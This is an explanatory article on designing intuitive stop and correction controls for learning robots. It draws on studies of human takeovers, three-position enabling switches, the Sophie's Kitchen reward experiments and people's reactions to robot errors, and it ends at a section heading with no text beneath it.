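# Designing intuitive human oversight for learning robots from observed user behaviour

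## What does overseeing a learning robot involve?

A learning robot changes its behaviour using data it collects while people use or supervise it. Overseeing one means watching it work and stepping in when it goes wrong, by voice, by hand or through a control. Overseers also teach the robot, whether or not they intend to, because what they do when it makes a mistake affects how it behaves later. An overseer may be a trained operator at a console or a passer-by who has never seen the robot before. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how such people react, and engineers use the findings to design stop controls, correction interfaces and learning rules.

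### A robot that sorts blocks

A person overseeing a learning robot might sit beside a workbench and watch an arm pick up coloured blocks and drop each one into the hole of the matching colour on a board. Laboratories run similar tasks. In *CrowdMAPS* (2026), a work on crowdsourced robot training, an arm sorts 5 cm cubes into 10 cm containers of the same colour. The instructions divide the job into 16 steps, including moving above a cube, descending to about 4 cm over it, turning the gripper to the grasp angle, closing the gripper, lifting the cube over its container and opening the gripper. Any step can fail. It is easy to see when the gripper closes beside a cube, but an arm carrying a red cube towards the yellow container looks competent until the person works out where it is heading.

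The arm's next movement depends on its policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a trained neural network. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write it as π(A | o), where o is the current observation (camera images, an instruction in words, and the robot's reading of its own joints) and A is a short sequence of upcoming movements. The policy assigns a probability to each possible sequence. Because many networks produce several movements at a time, a person who shouts may be reacting to a motion that the network generated a moment earlier.

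Training also needs a reward function, a numerical score of behaviour that the robot tries to maximise. Engineers either write it by hand or infer it from people. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple one that subtracts one point for every time step, nothing more for a successful finish, and a large penalty for a failure. Placing a block in the right hole would score −40 if it took 40 steps and −60 if it took 60. This score doesn't account for the fingers that a person may be resting beside the hole. For the robot to take account of them, it needs information from another source, most obviously the person on the spot.

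Many learning robots in 2026 run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* compares VLAs to language models, with text, images and robot data as input and a series of robot actions as output. Engineers take a network that has learned to connect images and text from the web, then train it further on recorded robot movements. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, by Kadam and Parsa's count.

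Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, add human interventions after training on demonstrations. They first train their model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot next attempts the task by itself while an expert operator monitors some of the attempts and takes over when it makes a mistake. The model then trains on the recordings, good and bad. After this training, one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and on some of the hardest tasks the method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains come from takeovers and unaided practice together, so they do not show how much the takeovers alone contributed. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) later presented a general-purpose model that the company says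 performs as well as models fine-tuned for single tasks.

Other groups do the same with whole fleets. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) pooled unaided runs and human interventions from 16 two-armed robots to improve one shared policy, which reached an average success rate of 95% across eight tasks. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), with 96 robots, used takeovers only to prepare the starting policy. Operators then provided much more limited oversight, resetting the scene and marking each attempt as a success or a failure.

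Besides giving a tick or a cross, the person at the bench can correct the robot, take control of it or stop it. A correction is any human input that changes how the robot is doing the task, such as a push on its wrist or the words "the other hole". A takeover is a correction in which the person controls the robot directly for a time and then hands control back. A stop ends or suspends the robot's motion without specifying what it should do instead. An emergency stop is a dedicated safety device that stops the robot and stays latched until someone deliberately resets it.

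Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, offer a compact way to keep these apart. They describe a supervising person by two functions. The first, g, gives the probability that the person steps in, considering the last few moments of the robot's behaviour. The second, π_h, describes the movements that the person then makes. With π_θ for the robot's own policy, the behaviour that an onlooker sees is a mixture:

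π′ = g · π_h + (1 − g) · π_θ

A takeover reveals something about both functions, *when* and *how*. A stop reveals only when.

### One act, two jobs

Suppose the arm is about to lower a red block into the yellow hole. The person takes the controls and places the block in the red hole instead. The block is now in the right place, so the first job is done. Meanwhile, the computer has recorded the camera images, the joint positions and every movement the person commanded. This record is training data, and supplying it is the second job, even if the person never thought about it.

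Data from human takeovers is valuable because it starts in the situations that the robot's own mistakes lead to. A policy that has learned only from demonstrations has mostly met situations that arise when a competent person is in charge. Once the gripper closes slightly off centre, the robot is in a situation the demonstrations seldom covered, where it is more likely to make another, bigger mistake. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) gives these compounding errors as the reason imitation alone so often yields a robot that succeeds half the time. *IntervenGen* (2024) divides each recorded run into "mistake" segments, which the robot produced, and "recovery" segments, which the human produced. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, and Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that leaving the arm alone also carries information, since a person who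 lets a motion continue presumably finds it acceptable.

Controlling the robot requires an input that ends the danger quickly, and almost any movement away from the hazard will do, but teaching requires a movement that the robot should repeat when it next meets the same situation. Suppose the arm swings towards a person's hand just as it brings a red block over the red hole, and the person grabs the forearm and wrenches it away. This ends the danger quickly, but it also gives the robot an example that pairs a picture of the right block over the right hole with a violent jerk backwards.

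The amount of harm depends on how the training software uses the recording. Amin and colleagues tag each action as positive if a second network estimates that it turned out well enough, and negative otherwise. They later run the robot in its "positive" mode. Actions from human corrections skip the estimate and always receive the positive tag, so the frightened wrench would go into the training set as good behaviour. Amin and colleagues write that this choice is reasonable "if we assume that human experts always provide good corrective actions". *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adopts the same rule for humanoid robots in shops.

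The people making these corrections at Physical Intelligence are expert operators who work by remote control, with nothing moving towards their hands. But Amin and colleagues acknowledge that intervening is still disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee corrections of consistent quality. The assumption that corrections are good becomes weaker when shoppers, patients or families oversee the robot instead. Some newer methods do not rely on this assumption. *HELP* (2026) describes ROVE, a method for humanoids that prioritises the high-value behaviour in recordings of mixed quality.

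It is well documented that people startle near robot arms. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) filmed people while an arm approached them and looked for jerking shoulders, evasive head and trunk movements, and freezing. But their coding scheme has no entry for a grab at the arm, so the frightened grab is best taken as a clear example of the conflict, not as a common event.

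People can also teach a robot badly when they are calm. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three tasks. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, about 40,000 of them under human control. The researchers graded the human actions with a reference network trained to estimate how promising each action is in a given situation. By this measure, the interventions were worse than ordinary human demonstrations and did not reliably improve the robot's prospects. In the same situations, the policy the robot eventually learned selected other actions, which the network rated at least as highly as the human ones.

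Part of this gap is disagreement, not incompetence. People and the final policy both succeeded in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts, and Teegavarapu and colleagues think the two had often settled on different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. The grader is also a trained network, and it may underrate a sound grasp of a kind that was rare in its training data. The finding still matters for design, because a person can rescue a task with a movement that conflicts with everything else the robot is learning.

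A correction may also be good only in part. *BEE* (2026) starts from the observation that human corrections are reliable along some dimensions of movement and variable along others. Someone rescuing a block might carefully control its height above the board but not its sideways path. The purpose of the movement can also be unclear. *OopsieRecover* (2026) treats an intervention as partial evidence of a principle. If the person lifts a red block away from the yellow hole, the principle could be "match the colours" or "keep away while my hand is there", and the recorded movement fits both. The method therefore collects a verbal description along with the correction.

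A modest remedy for the frightened grab is to learn from when it happened and ignore how the person moved the robot. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a supervisor blocks catastrophic actions, and each block counts as strong negative feedback on the robot's action. Treated this way, a grab warns the robot about what it was doing without teaching it to imitate the pull. To apply this, the software must first tell a stop from a correction, and the person usually won't say which they meant.

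### What "intuitive" can mean

Designers tend to call their own controls intuitive, so the word needs a definition that a control can fail to meet. *Implementation and Evaluation of multimodal input/output channels for task-based industrial robot programming* (2015) provides one: "the subconscious application of prior knowledge that leads to effective interaction". Prior knowledge implies that people get the control right the first time, without instruction. Effective interaction implies that they are quick, make few errors and spend little effort.

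Researchers can measure all of this in bench tests. They can seat newcomers beside the arm without explaining the control and count how many get the intended effect on the first try. They can also time how long after a wrong turn the arm responds to the person, and count wrong inputs and unintended stops. Researchers commonly measure effort with a questionnaire. *HAT* (2022), a study of a head-worn robot controller, used the NASA TLX, a standard rating of workload.

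Less direct signs help too. *Hiding task-oriented programming complexity* (2023), an industrial case study, counted the questions users asked while programming a robot, on the assumption that people ask fewer when they understand more. *LIMIT* (2023) had people use signals from the interface to guide a robot arm towards a position they could not see, and measured the length of the path they took, since a long path meant backtracking. Asking people directly is a less sensitive measure. Users in that study rated the new interface as more intuitive than the alternative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

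People may call an interface "intuitive" because they can use it correctly the first time or because it becomes easy with practice, but these are separate qualities. In *Independence in the Home* (2023), a man with quadriplegia, referred to as Henry, drove a mobile robot around his house with a head-worn interface. He finished 13 of 17 set tasks without an error that required a researcher to reset anything. When the researchers asked whether the interface was intuitive, he said it took some practice but the controls became "reflexive after a few days". Needing a few days of practice is fine for a tool someone uses daily, but it makes a stop control useless to a visitor who needs it within the first minute.

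A design can also do well on one measure and badly on another. A robot that halts at any shout might do very well on first use but badly on errors, if it also halts whenever somebody at the next bench raises their voice.

### From watching people to testing a control

Designers can base a design on what people do, rather than on their own intuition, in four steps: observe people, model their behaviour, build a mechanism from the model, and test it with new people. Kirschner and colleagues followed all four steps in their startle study, though they built a speed limiter rather than a stop control.

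They began with 29 people, who each answered a quiz on a tablet to keep them mentally occupied, as in assembly work. A robot arm approached and stopped at one of six distances from the tablet's edge, ranging from 25 cm to 0 cm. It moved at 0.25 metres per second in one set of trials and at 0.55 to 1 metre per second in another. Two coders independently checked the video for signs of startle or surprise, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.805, where 1 is perfect agreement).

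The model is a table that gives the share of approaches that startled people, for combinations of speed and distance. The researchers set the tolerated risk of startling someone at 15%, which gives a maximum speed for each distance. Within 30 cm of the person, the arm moves at the lowest of three speeds: the speed the task calls for, the maximum that injury data permit, and the maximum based on the startle risk.

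Eleven people took part in the test. Kirschner and colleagues report success at five of the six distances. At the sixth and closest, the two coders saw startle in 25% and 50% of approaches, although the arm was moving at only 0.03 metres per second. The count of five is slightly generous, because at 5 cm one coder's figure was below the target (14%) and the other's was above it (19%). With so few participants, that difference amounts to a single reaction.

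Errors in the modelling step affect every later step, because developers often test learning methods on simulated people before they involve real ones. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms by their success with human supervisors, then repeated the ranking with three kinds of simulated supervisor. The one that tends to step in when progress stalls reproduced the human ranking exactly. The other two matched it less well: one responds to single bad actions, which is a common assumption in the field, and the other intervenes at random. A developer who used the wrong simulated supervisor could well have picked the wrong algorithm, although the comparison covered only six algorithms and the researchers had tuned the best-matching model on human data.

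The choice of people and moments matters as much. Kirschner and colleagues left each participant's first encounter with the approaching arm out of their table because participants, not yet expecting the arm to come, were startled far more than in later encounters. Leaving it out is defensible for workers who will share a bench with the robot for months. But a visitor who has to stop the block-placing arm is meeting it for the first time, so a test of a stop control has to include people who have never met the robot and count their first reaction.

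## How have observed reactions been turned into robot controls before?

Two older designs were based on what people did without instruction. Switch makers designed a safety switch around how people's hands react when they are frightened, and researchers at the MIT Media Lab changed a learning algorithm to suit the way people praise and scold a simulated robot. International standards now include the switch, although its makers published very little data on startled people. The MIT work produced plenty of data, but nearly all of it came from a computer game.

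### A switch for a startled hand

To program a factory robot, a worker often stands within its reach and uses a handheld controller, called a teach pendant, to move the arm from one point to the next. The pendant has an enabling switch, which doesn't move the robot but must be held for the robot to move. The older dead-man switch had only two positions, on and off. If the arm lurched and the worker let go, the robot stopped, but if the worker clenched the pendant instead, the switch stayed pressed and the arm kept moving.

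In an emergency, some people seem to let go of what they are holding, while others grip it tighter. The American robot safety standard of 1999, ANSI/RIA R15.06, has a note on tests in which people facing an emergency might "release an object, or hold on tighter", as reproduced in a switch maker's data sheet on ManualsLib. In Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* (2002), Jeff Fryman, then director of standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, called the tighter hold a "death grip". He thought it particularly likely when the object is supposed to protect the person holding it, and an enabling switch is meant to do that.

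The remedy was a third position, which Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues describe in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery*. A light squeeze moves the switch from position 1 (off) to position 2 (on), which allows the robot to move. Letting go returns it to position 1, and squeezing harder pushes it to position 3, which is also off. When the hand relaxes from position 3, the switch stays off all the way back to position 1, so the worker has to let go and squeeze lightly again before the robot can move. Otherwise, a worker who clenched in fright and then relaxed would pass back through position 2 and let the robot restart while the danger was still there.

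Teaching a robot can take a whole day, so people may hold the switch for hours, according to Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics*. A worker who concentrates on the arm pays less attention to the switch, and the grip slackens or tightens. They therefore wanted a light middle position and a clear jump in force before position 3. In their designs, the middle position takes about 3 newtons, roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Reaching position 3 takes about 15 newtons in the 1997 version and about 25 in the newer one. The hand can slacken by about 1 mm before the switch turns off. They also preferred a handle that the whole hand squeezes to one with a thumb button, partly because it tires the fingers less and partly because a startled clench acts directly on the switch.

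Standards bodies adopted the design in stages. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, set out how a three-position switch must behave if a machine has one. The American standard required the switch on the pendants of new robots, and ISO 10218-1, the international standard for industrial robots, adopted that requirement in 2006. ISO 10218-1 also specified that if two people with enabling switches are inside the safeguarded area, the robot may move only while both hold their switches in the middle position. In October 2006, IEC 60947-5-8 limited the force needed to hold the middle position to 10 newtons and required that reaching position 3 take at least twice the holding force. Committees have since revised some of these standards.

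The evidence about startled people is harder to trace. Fukui, Miyauchi and their co-authors worked for IDEC, a Japanese company that makes these switches and, by its own account, initiated the work on the 2006 force standard. Neither paper reports a trial with participants, so we can't tell from them how many people let go, how many clenched, or how hard they squeezed. Miyauchi and colleagues refer instead to checks by Japan's Research Institute of Industrial Safety, a government body, and to the note in the American standard. Fryman wrote from outside IDEC, but he cites only "studies and anecdotal information". The "RIA" in the American standard's name is his association, so his article and the note may rest on the same tests. He adds that surveys found users generally satisfied with the switch, but satisfaction with it in ordinary work doesn't establish that a frightened squeeze stopped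 a robot.

The design doesn't need the missing counts, because one switch covers both people who let go and people who clench, whatever the proportion of each. It fails if people do something else, such as freeze with a steady, light grip, which leaves the switch in the middle position and the robot free to move. Kirschner and colleagues included freezing among the reactions they looked for in their startle study, but Fukui and colleagues consider only workers who let go or clench.

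### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

Sophie's Kitchen is a computer game in which the player trains a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal used it to find out how people teach when they can only give rewards. Sophie can turn left or right, pick an object up, put it down, or use it on another object. The task is to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, end the attempt. Players cannot give commands, but they can drag the mouse up to send a positive reward, at most +1, or down to send a negative one, at worst −1.

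Sophie learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate, Q, of how good each action is in each situation. Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, gives the update that follows every action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.3 × [r + 0.75 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here, s is the situation, a is the action Sophie has just taken, r is the reward, and s′ is the situation that results. The "max" term is the highest estimate among the actions available next. Suppose all estimates start at zero, Sophie picks up the flour, and the player sends +1. Ignoring the game's small penalty for each step, the estimate for picking up the flour rises to 0.3. The formula always credits the reward to the action just taken, so it cannot represent a reward that the player intends as "do this next".

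In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, by Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 18 people trained Sophie. Players could click on an object to show that a reward was about that object, and the instructions described every message as feedback. Still, 15 of the 18 used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next. They rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which could only sensibly mean "pick this up". For eight players, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. If Sophie has just put down the spoon and the player rewards the bowl, the software raises its estimate of the value of putting down the spoon.

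The players also praised more than they scolded, with an average of 69.8% of a player's rewards being positive. Most players already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, which counts against what Thomaz and colleagues first suspected, that the praise reflected Sophie's improvement. They also suggest that players may have been encouraging Sophie, as they would a child, or may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

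The rate of rewards rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to tire of sending them. The average over whole sessions was 0.77 rewards per action. Several players said that they gave more once they realised their rewards were working. Many also stopped clicking on objects because it "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the software treated an object reward like any other.

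The participants rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, which the researchers considered above average. All but one managed to teach the task. A software error interrupted four sessions, so some of the analyses used only the 13 complete ones.

### Four changes to the game

In an early draft, Thomaz and Breazeal (2005) based three changes on the study: a separate channel for guidance, behaviour that makes the learner easier to understand, and a response to errors. They later added a channel for encouragement.

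With the guidance channel, a player right-clicks on an object to draw Sophie's attention to it. Sophie waits 1.5 seconds before each action and, if a click arrives, chooses at random among the actions that involve that object. Players still use the reward slider to judge what Sophie has just done, so a player can now ask Sophie to take the bowl without accidentally rewarding it for putting down the spoon.

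Sophie responds to errors with an "undo". When a player sends a reward below −0.25, Sophie reverses its last action if that action has an opposite. For example, it can turn back or put down an object it has just picked up, but it cannot take eggs out of a bowl. The negative reward still lowers the estimate.

Thomaz tested guidance with players in the laboratory and undo with 97 online players. Judging by the degrees of freedom in her statistics, there were 28 laboratory players.

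| Average per player | Lab: reward only | Lab: with guidance | Online: reward only | Online: with undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed attempts before the first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Actions needed to learn the task | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Different situations visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

Guidance cut actions by 55% and failed attempts by 38%. Undo cut failed attempts by 37%, but its 12% reduction in actions was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). Failures matter more for a physical robot, since a few hundred extra movements take time but a failure may break something. The laboratory and online figures are not comparable, because online players needed far fewer actions even without the changes, and Sophie never had more than five actions to choose from at once, compared with up to seven in the original game.

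Some of the benefit of guidance is almost automatic, because any sensible click removes most of the wrong choices, but ordinary people might not have clicked sensibly. Thomaz had also trained Sophie personally on a shortened version of the task, ten times with guidance and ten times without, using a strict routine meant to show the best case. In her runs, guidance cut actions by 39% and failed attempts by 48%. Ordinary players made roughly similar savings, so people do not seem to need expert knowledge of the algorithm to use guidance well.

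The third change, gaze, was meant to help players see when Sophie needed guidance. Before acting, Sophie turns for one second towards the object involved in each action that it currently rates about equally, so several glances in a row mean that no action stands out. Thomaz compared online players with and without this behaviour, 53 people by the same reckoning. The share of players' guidance given when Sophie had three or more options of similar value was 36% without gaze and 48% with it. The share given when Sophie had three or fewer was 85% without gaze and 79% with it. Moments with exactly three options count in both figures. Players with gaze were thus somewhat better at giving guidance when it was useful.

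This is weaker evidence than the results for guidance and undo. Thomaz used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and the rise from 36% to 48% would narrowly miss the usual threshold in a two-tailed test. Each glance also lasted a second, so players had the most time to respond when Sophie had many options, which may account for part of the effect.

Thomaz also tested such cues on a physical robot, a humanoid with an expressive face named Leonardo. Each participant taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them all on. For half of the participants, Leonardo looked where they pointed, nodded, and shrugged when it had not understood. For the others, it looked straight ahead except to glance at a button before pressing or pointing to it, and revealed its state only when asked. Thomaz excluded three of the 21 sessions, which left nine people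 in each group. The average time was 105 seconds with the cues and 176 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.082). In sessions with at least two errors, the gap was much wider, at 112 seconds against 293. However, there were few such sessions, and the cues may have affected which sessions had that many errors. A more direct result is that people asked the robot to point to a button to check what it had learned 1.4 times on average with the cues and 6.9 times without. With the cues, they could see from its gaze whether it had followed them.

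The encouragement channel addressed the surplus of praise. MacQuarrie (2012), a student's summary of Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article, describes a version in which players could reward Sophie itself, separately from its actions. Their other rewards were then more evenly split between positive and negative, which fits the idea that some of the praise had been encouragement. Because this account is second-hand, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Players may instead have stopped scolding because it had no visible effect. Thomaz's undo test does not rule this out, because it measured how well Sophie learned, not whether people scolded more.

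Negative feedback can also be ambiguous. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal argue in *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback* that it concerns both the past action and what should happen next. Sophie responds by going back a step, while Leonardo, after "no" or "not quite", stays where it is and waits for the person to lead it through the rest of the task. If someone says "no" to an arm that is holding a red block over the yellow hole, the arm could return the block to the table or wait for directions to the red hole. Thomaz expects that a learning robot will need both responses, which leaves open how it should choose between them.

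### A reflex and a habit

A startled grip probably depends little on what the worker believes about the robot, so the switch that suits this year's arm should also suit next year's, even if a neural network has replaced the program. Teaching habits are less stable. Sophie's players dropped one kind of input and increased another within a single session, depending on what seemed to work. These habits are therefore partly a response to the particular learner, and improving the learner may change them. Thomaz recruited new players to test her changes, and a designer who updates a robot's learning software would have to do the same. The alternative is to train people to give the input that the algorithm expects, which is hard to arrange for visitors and customers.

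The two cases also differ in whether the system needs to distinguish what people mean by their input. Letting go and clenching are different acts, but the switch stops the robot for both because stopping is right in either case. Sophie's players used one slider for judgement, guidance and encouragement, and Sophie learned better once guidance had its own channel. A robot that hears a shout can safely treat all its possible meanings alike when deciding whether to stop, but it has to distinguish them to learn from the shout.

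Separate channels can delay feedback, however. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* proposes four buttons, two for praising or criticising what a robot has done and two for what it shows it is about to do. The proposal builds on TAMER, a method in which the robot learns to predict a person's feedback and chooses the actions it expects them to reward most. Four buttons would remove the ambiguity that misled Sophie, but a person watching an arm swing the wrong way would have to find the right button before responding.

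An enabling switch could mislead a learning robot. If the software counts every stop as criticism of the arm's last movement, a tired hand that slackens by a little over a millimetre would count against a good grasp. Some of the switches that Fukui and colleagues describe have an extra contact that distinguishes position 1 (released) from position 3 (squeezed hard), so the software could record the two separately. A hard squeeze takes several times the holding force and is less likely to come from fatigue, so it might be the better sign of alarm. This is a guess based on the forces and would need testing with people.

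Sophie's numbers should not be applied to a workbench. The players faced no danger, and the laboratory group earned more money for a better-trained Sophie, so they had good reason to be patient teachers. The switch has a more basic limit because it protects only a person who is already holding it. A visitor who walks up to the block-sorting arm empty-handed cannot stop it by clenching their hands.

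## What do people do when a robot makes a mistake?

Sophie's players could respond only with a slider and a few clicks, and a worker holding a teach pendant has only a switch. When people are free to respond to a robot's mistake as they like, most talk. They also look around for help, smile or laugh, and sometimes correct the mistake by hand. Command gestures, such as a raised palm, are common when researchers ask for a gesture but can be rare otherwise.

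When a robot makes a mistake, people react with natural cues, which are words, gestures, touches or expressions that they haven't learned as commands. Researchers collect these cues in two main ways. They film people while a robot fails in front of them, often in a Wizard of Oz study, where a hidden person controls the robot but participants believe it is acting on its own. Or they run an elicitation study, where they show people an intended effect, such as the robot stopping, and ask which gesture or word they would use to cause it.

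### Sorting laundry with a trainee robot

In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to help a "trainee robot" sort twelve items of clothing into four baskets. A professional actor in mirrored sunglasses played the robot, and the researchers had not told participants to expect a person. A screen showed which basket each item belonged in. The participant put the item on the table and told the actor what to do with it in their own words and gestures.

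The actor made no deliberate errors with 16 participants. With the other 26, the actor made deliberate errors on items 5, 7, 8, 10, 11 and 12, most often by dropping the item in the wrong basket. For half of this group, the actor waited for the participant to put the item back on the table and repeat the instruction. For the other half, the actor retrieved the item after the participant pointed out the error.

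Participants often treated an error as a chance to teach. They spoke noticeably louder, repeated the instruction, added detail and sometimes explained what had gone wrong. One participant specified the basket "on your right hand side that is nearest to you" and said which one to avoid. When the actor threw a garment at another participant, that person laughed and said, "I'm not a basket, this is a basket". Some people spoke up before the error happened. One said "No, not that one" as the actor was about to drop an item in the wrong basket. An early "no" is especially useful because the robot can still change course.

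Other participants blamed themselves. They apologised, laughed nervously and wondered whether their instructions had been wrong. One apologised and asked, "can you please take it out of that basket?" Participants said "sorry" 31 times and "please" 420 times on items with an error, compared with 15 and 244 times on items without one. These counts show that people often phrase corrections as requests. They don't establish that errors make people more polite, because an error usually leads to at least one extra request, and so another chance to say "please".

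Reactions usually weakened as the errors continued. At the first error, one participant laughed, smiled and bent towards the actor, but at the fourth only smiled and said "ok". Barnard and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptance or resignation. Some participants showed no immediate reaction to an error. They looked just as they did when the actor succeeded, then repeated the instruction more clearly.

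The researchers also counted movements on video. Dividing their totals by the number of participants gives these averages:

| Average per participant | No planned errors | Errors, actor does not help | Errors, actor helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staring | 20.6 | 34.1 | 37.7 |
| Pointing with a still finger | 9.8 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Touching their own body | 7.1 | 12.6 | 15.4 |
| Moving towards the "robot" | 7.3 | 13.1 | 7.1 |

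Barnard and colleagues report no statistical tests on these counts. An error also meant more work, so some of the increase may reflect longer sessions. The increase in the last row is probably not a reaction to errors as such, because it appears only where participants had to fetch the clothes themselves.

The study's main limitation is that a human actor played the robot. People apologise to each other out of habit and may not do the same with a robot arm, although some participants said they had used the strategies they use with smart assistants. The researchers also told the actors to avoid errors that would require participants to touch them or take things from them, so the study was unlikely to record anyone grabbing the robot's arm. Barnard and colleagues propose a follow-up with a real robot arm controlled by a hidden operator.

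### Talking to robots, and about them

People also mainly use speech with a real industrial arm. In *Robots and Wizards*, Strazdas, Hintz and colleagues (2020) ran a Wizard of Oz study in which 36 people got an arm to hand over cubes, spell a word with them and build a small pyramid. An operator in another room controlled the arm and made it fail twice on purpose. It first stacked a cube on another instead of placing it on its marked spot, and later crashed the last cube into the nearly finished pyramid. All the participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the operator.

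Of the 36 participants, 35 used speech at least once, and 72% combined it with pointing, as in "put it here". When the arm did not understand, participants repeated themselves or tried something else. When it had trouble placing a cube across two others, most stopped describing the goal and began to steer it. At some point, 92% used spoken directions and 36% used directional gestures. A correction may therefore be much more detailed than the instruction it replaces. Someone who began with "put the red block in the red hole" may later guide the gripper to the left a little at a time, so the robot needs to interpret both goals and small movement commands.

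Strazdas and colleagues suspect that voice assistants such as Alexa had shaped what people expected. The setting may also have encouraged speech, because the laboratory was quiet and participants had been told that the robot could recognise speech and gestures.

When a robot makes a mistake in public, much of what people say is not meant for the robot. In *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks. It sometimes left out the capsule or the cup, or failed to press the button. The 49 participants, some of them in groups, saw 43 errors. They talked during 49% of the errors but addressed the robot during only 14%, and in groups they mostly talked to each other. They still volunteered information about what had gone wrong. A robot could therefore learn from a remark to a friend, such as "it forgot the cup",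 if it could separate such remarks from unrelated chat. This robot did not converse and corrected its planned errors by itself, so participants had little reason to instruct it.

### Faces, glances and standing still

*Systematic analysis of video data from different human–robot interaction studies* (Giuliani, Mirnig and colleagues, 2015) reports the widest collection of reactions. It covers 201 videos of 137 people with a robot bartender, a robot assembly partner, a robot that asked pedestrians for directions, and a small humanoid that people taught by moving its limbs. In the 578 error situations in these videos, the researchers counted 1,279 head movements, 947 utterances, 484 facial expressions, 272 body movements and 248 hand gestures.

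Many of the head movements were glances back and forth between the robot and the experimenter, a companion or an object, as if people were looking for a way out of the problem. People pointed only 21 times, but 427 of the 578 errors were breaches of social convention, such as asking for directions again after acknowledging the answer, which give a person little to point at. Barnard and colleagues' participants had to tell four baskets apart and had been asked to use gestures, and they pointed with a still finger 590 times. The task seems to influence how much people gesture.

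People smiled 314 times during the error situations. Giuliani and colleagues interpret this as frustration, citing an experiment in which 90% of people smiled while filling in a frustrating web form. They had no questionnaire answers to confirm this, and people may have been amused instead. According to the workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots*, the same team later found that participants liked a deliberately faulty robot better than a flawless one. Whether the smiles show frustration or amusement, a robot that treated every smile as praise could learn to repeat its mistakes.

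Laughter is just as unreliable. In the coffee study, people laughed at 35% of errors, but in 33% of interactions they also laughed at moments unrelated to any error. The two figures don't show how much an error raises the chance of a laugh, because the first is a share of errors and the second is a share of interactions.

People may also react more visibly to a robot's errors when someone else is present. Giuliani and colleagues recorded an average of 0.22 laughs per error when the experimenter was visible and 0.01 when the experimenter was hidden. However, the experimenter was hidden mainly in the assembly study, where people worked alone with the robot on a different task, so the task could explain the difference. If company is the cause, people alone at home will give a robot fewer visible cues than laboratory recordings suggest.

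Participants sometimes stood still at the start of an error, which Giuliani and colleagues attribute to stress. They give no count, but freezing matters because the enabling switch does not detect it.

All these counts depend on what the researchers regarded as an error. When the robot told someone it had not understood them, one of Giuliani and colleagues' raters tended to see a technical fault, while the other could see an ordinary conversational repair. *Should robots display what they hear* warns that participants may find a robot's behaviour entirely appropriate even when it is a technical error. A person who does not react may therefore have seen no mistake.

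### Fixing it by hand

Some people fix the result themselves instead of having the robot do it. After the actor failed to pick up an item, one participant in Barnard and colleagues' study stopped giving instructions and said, "I'll pick it up for you!" Another repeatedly took clothes out of the wrong basket before asking the actor to try again, although in that version of the task the actor was waiting for the participant to do this.

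Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling Human Intentions to Service Robots*, saw the same impulse where participants had no need to act on it. Each of the 24 participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the real scene, and sat with two actors playing potential employers. A virtual robot waiter interrupted the conversation in 13 ways, and the participant had to signal a response to each. The researchers asked participants to assume that the robot could recognise any cue. When the robot began to spill a drink, the most common response was still to reach out and hold the drink, even though it was only an image. In 54% of the responses, participants later reported this as their only cue.

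This kind of repair gives a learning robot very little data. If someone moves a red block by hand from the yellow hole to the red one, the robot's joints don't record the correction as they would during a takeover. Only a camera pointed at the board can show that the person changed the outcome. A system that checked only the block's final position might count the robot's attempt as a success.

There is much less evidence about people touching the robot. The actors in the laundry study avoided errors that would call for physical contact, and the coffee robot paused and told people to move away whenever its camera detected a hand in its workspace. Some of Strazdas and colleagues' participants did guide the arm by hand. People may therefore have rarely pushed or grabbed the robots because of how the studies were set up, more than because they were disinclined to.

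### Asking people for a stop gesture

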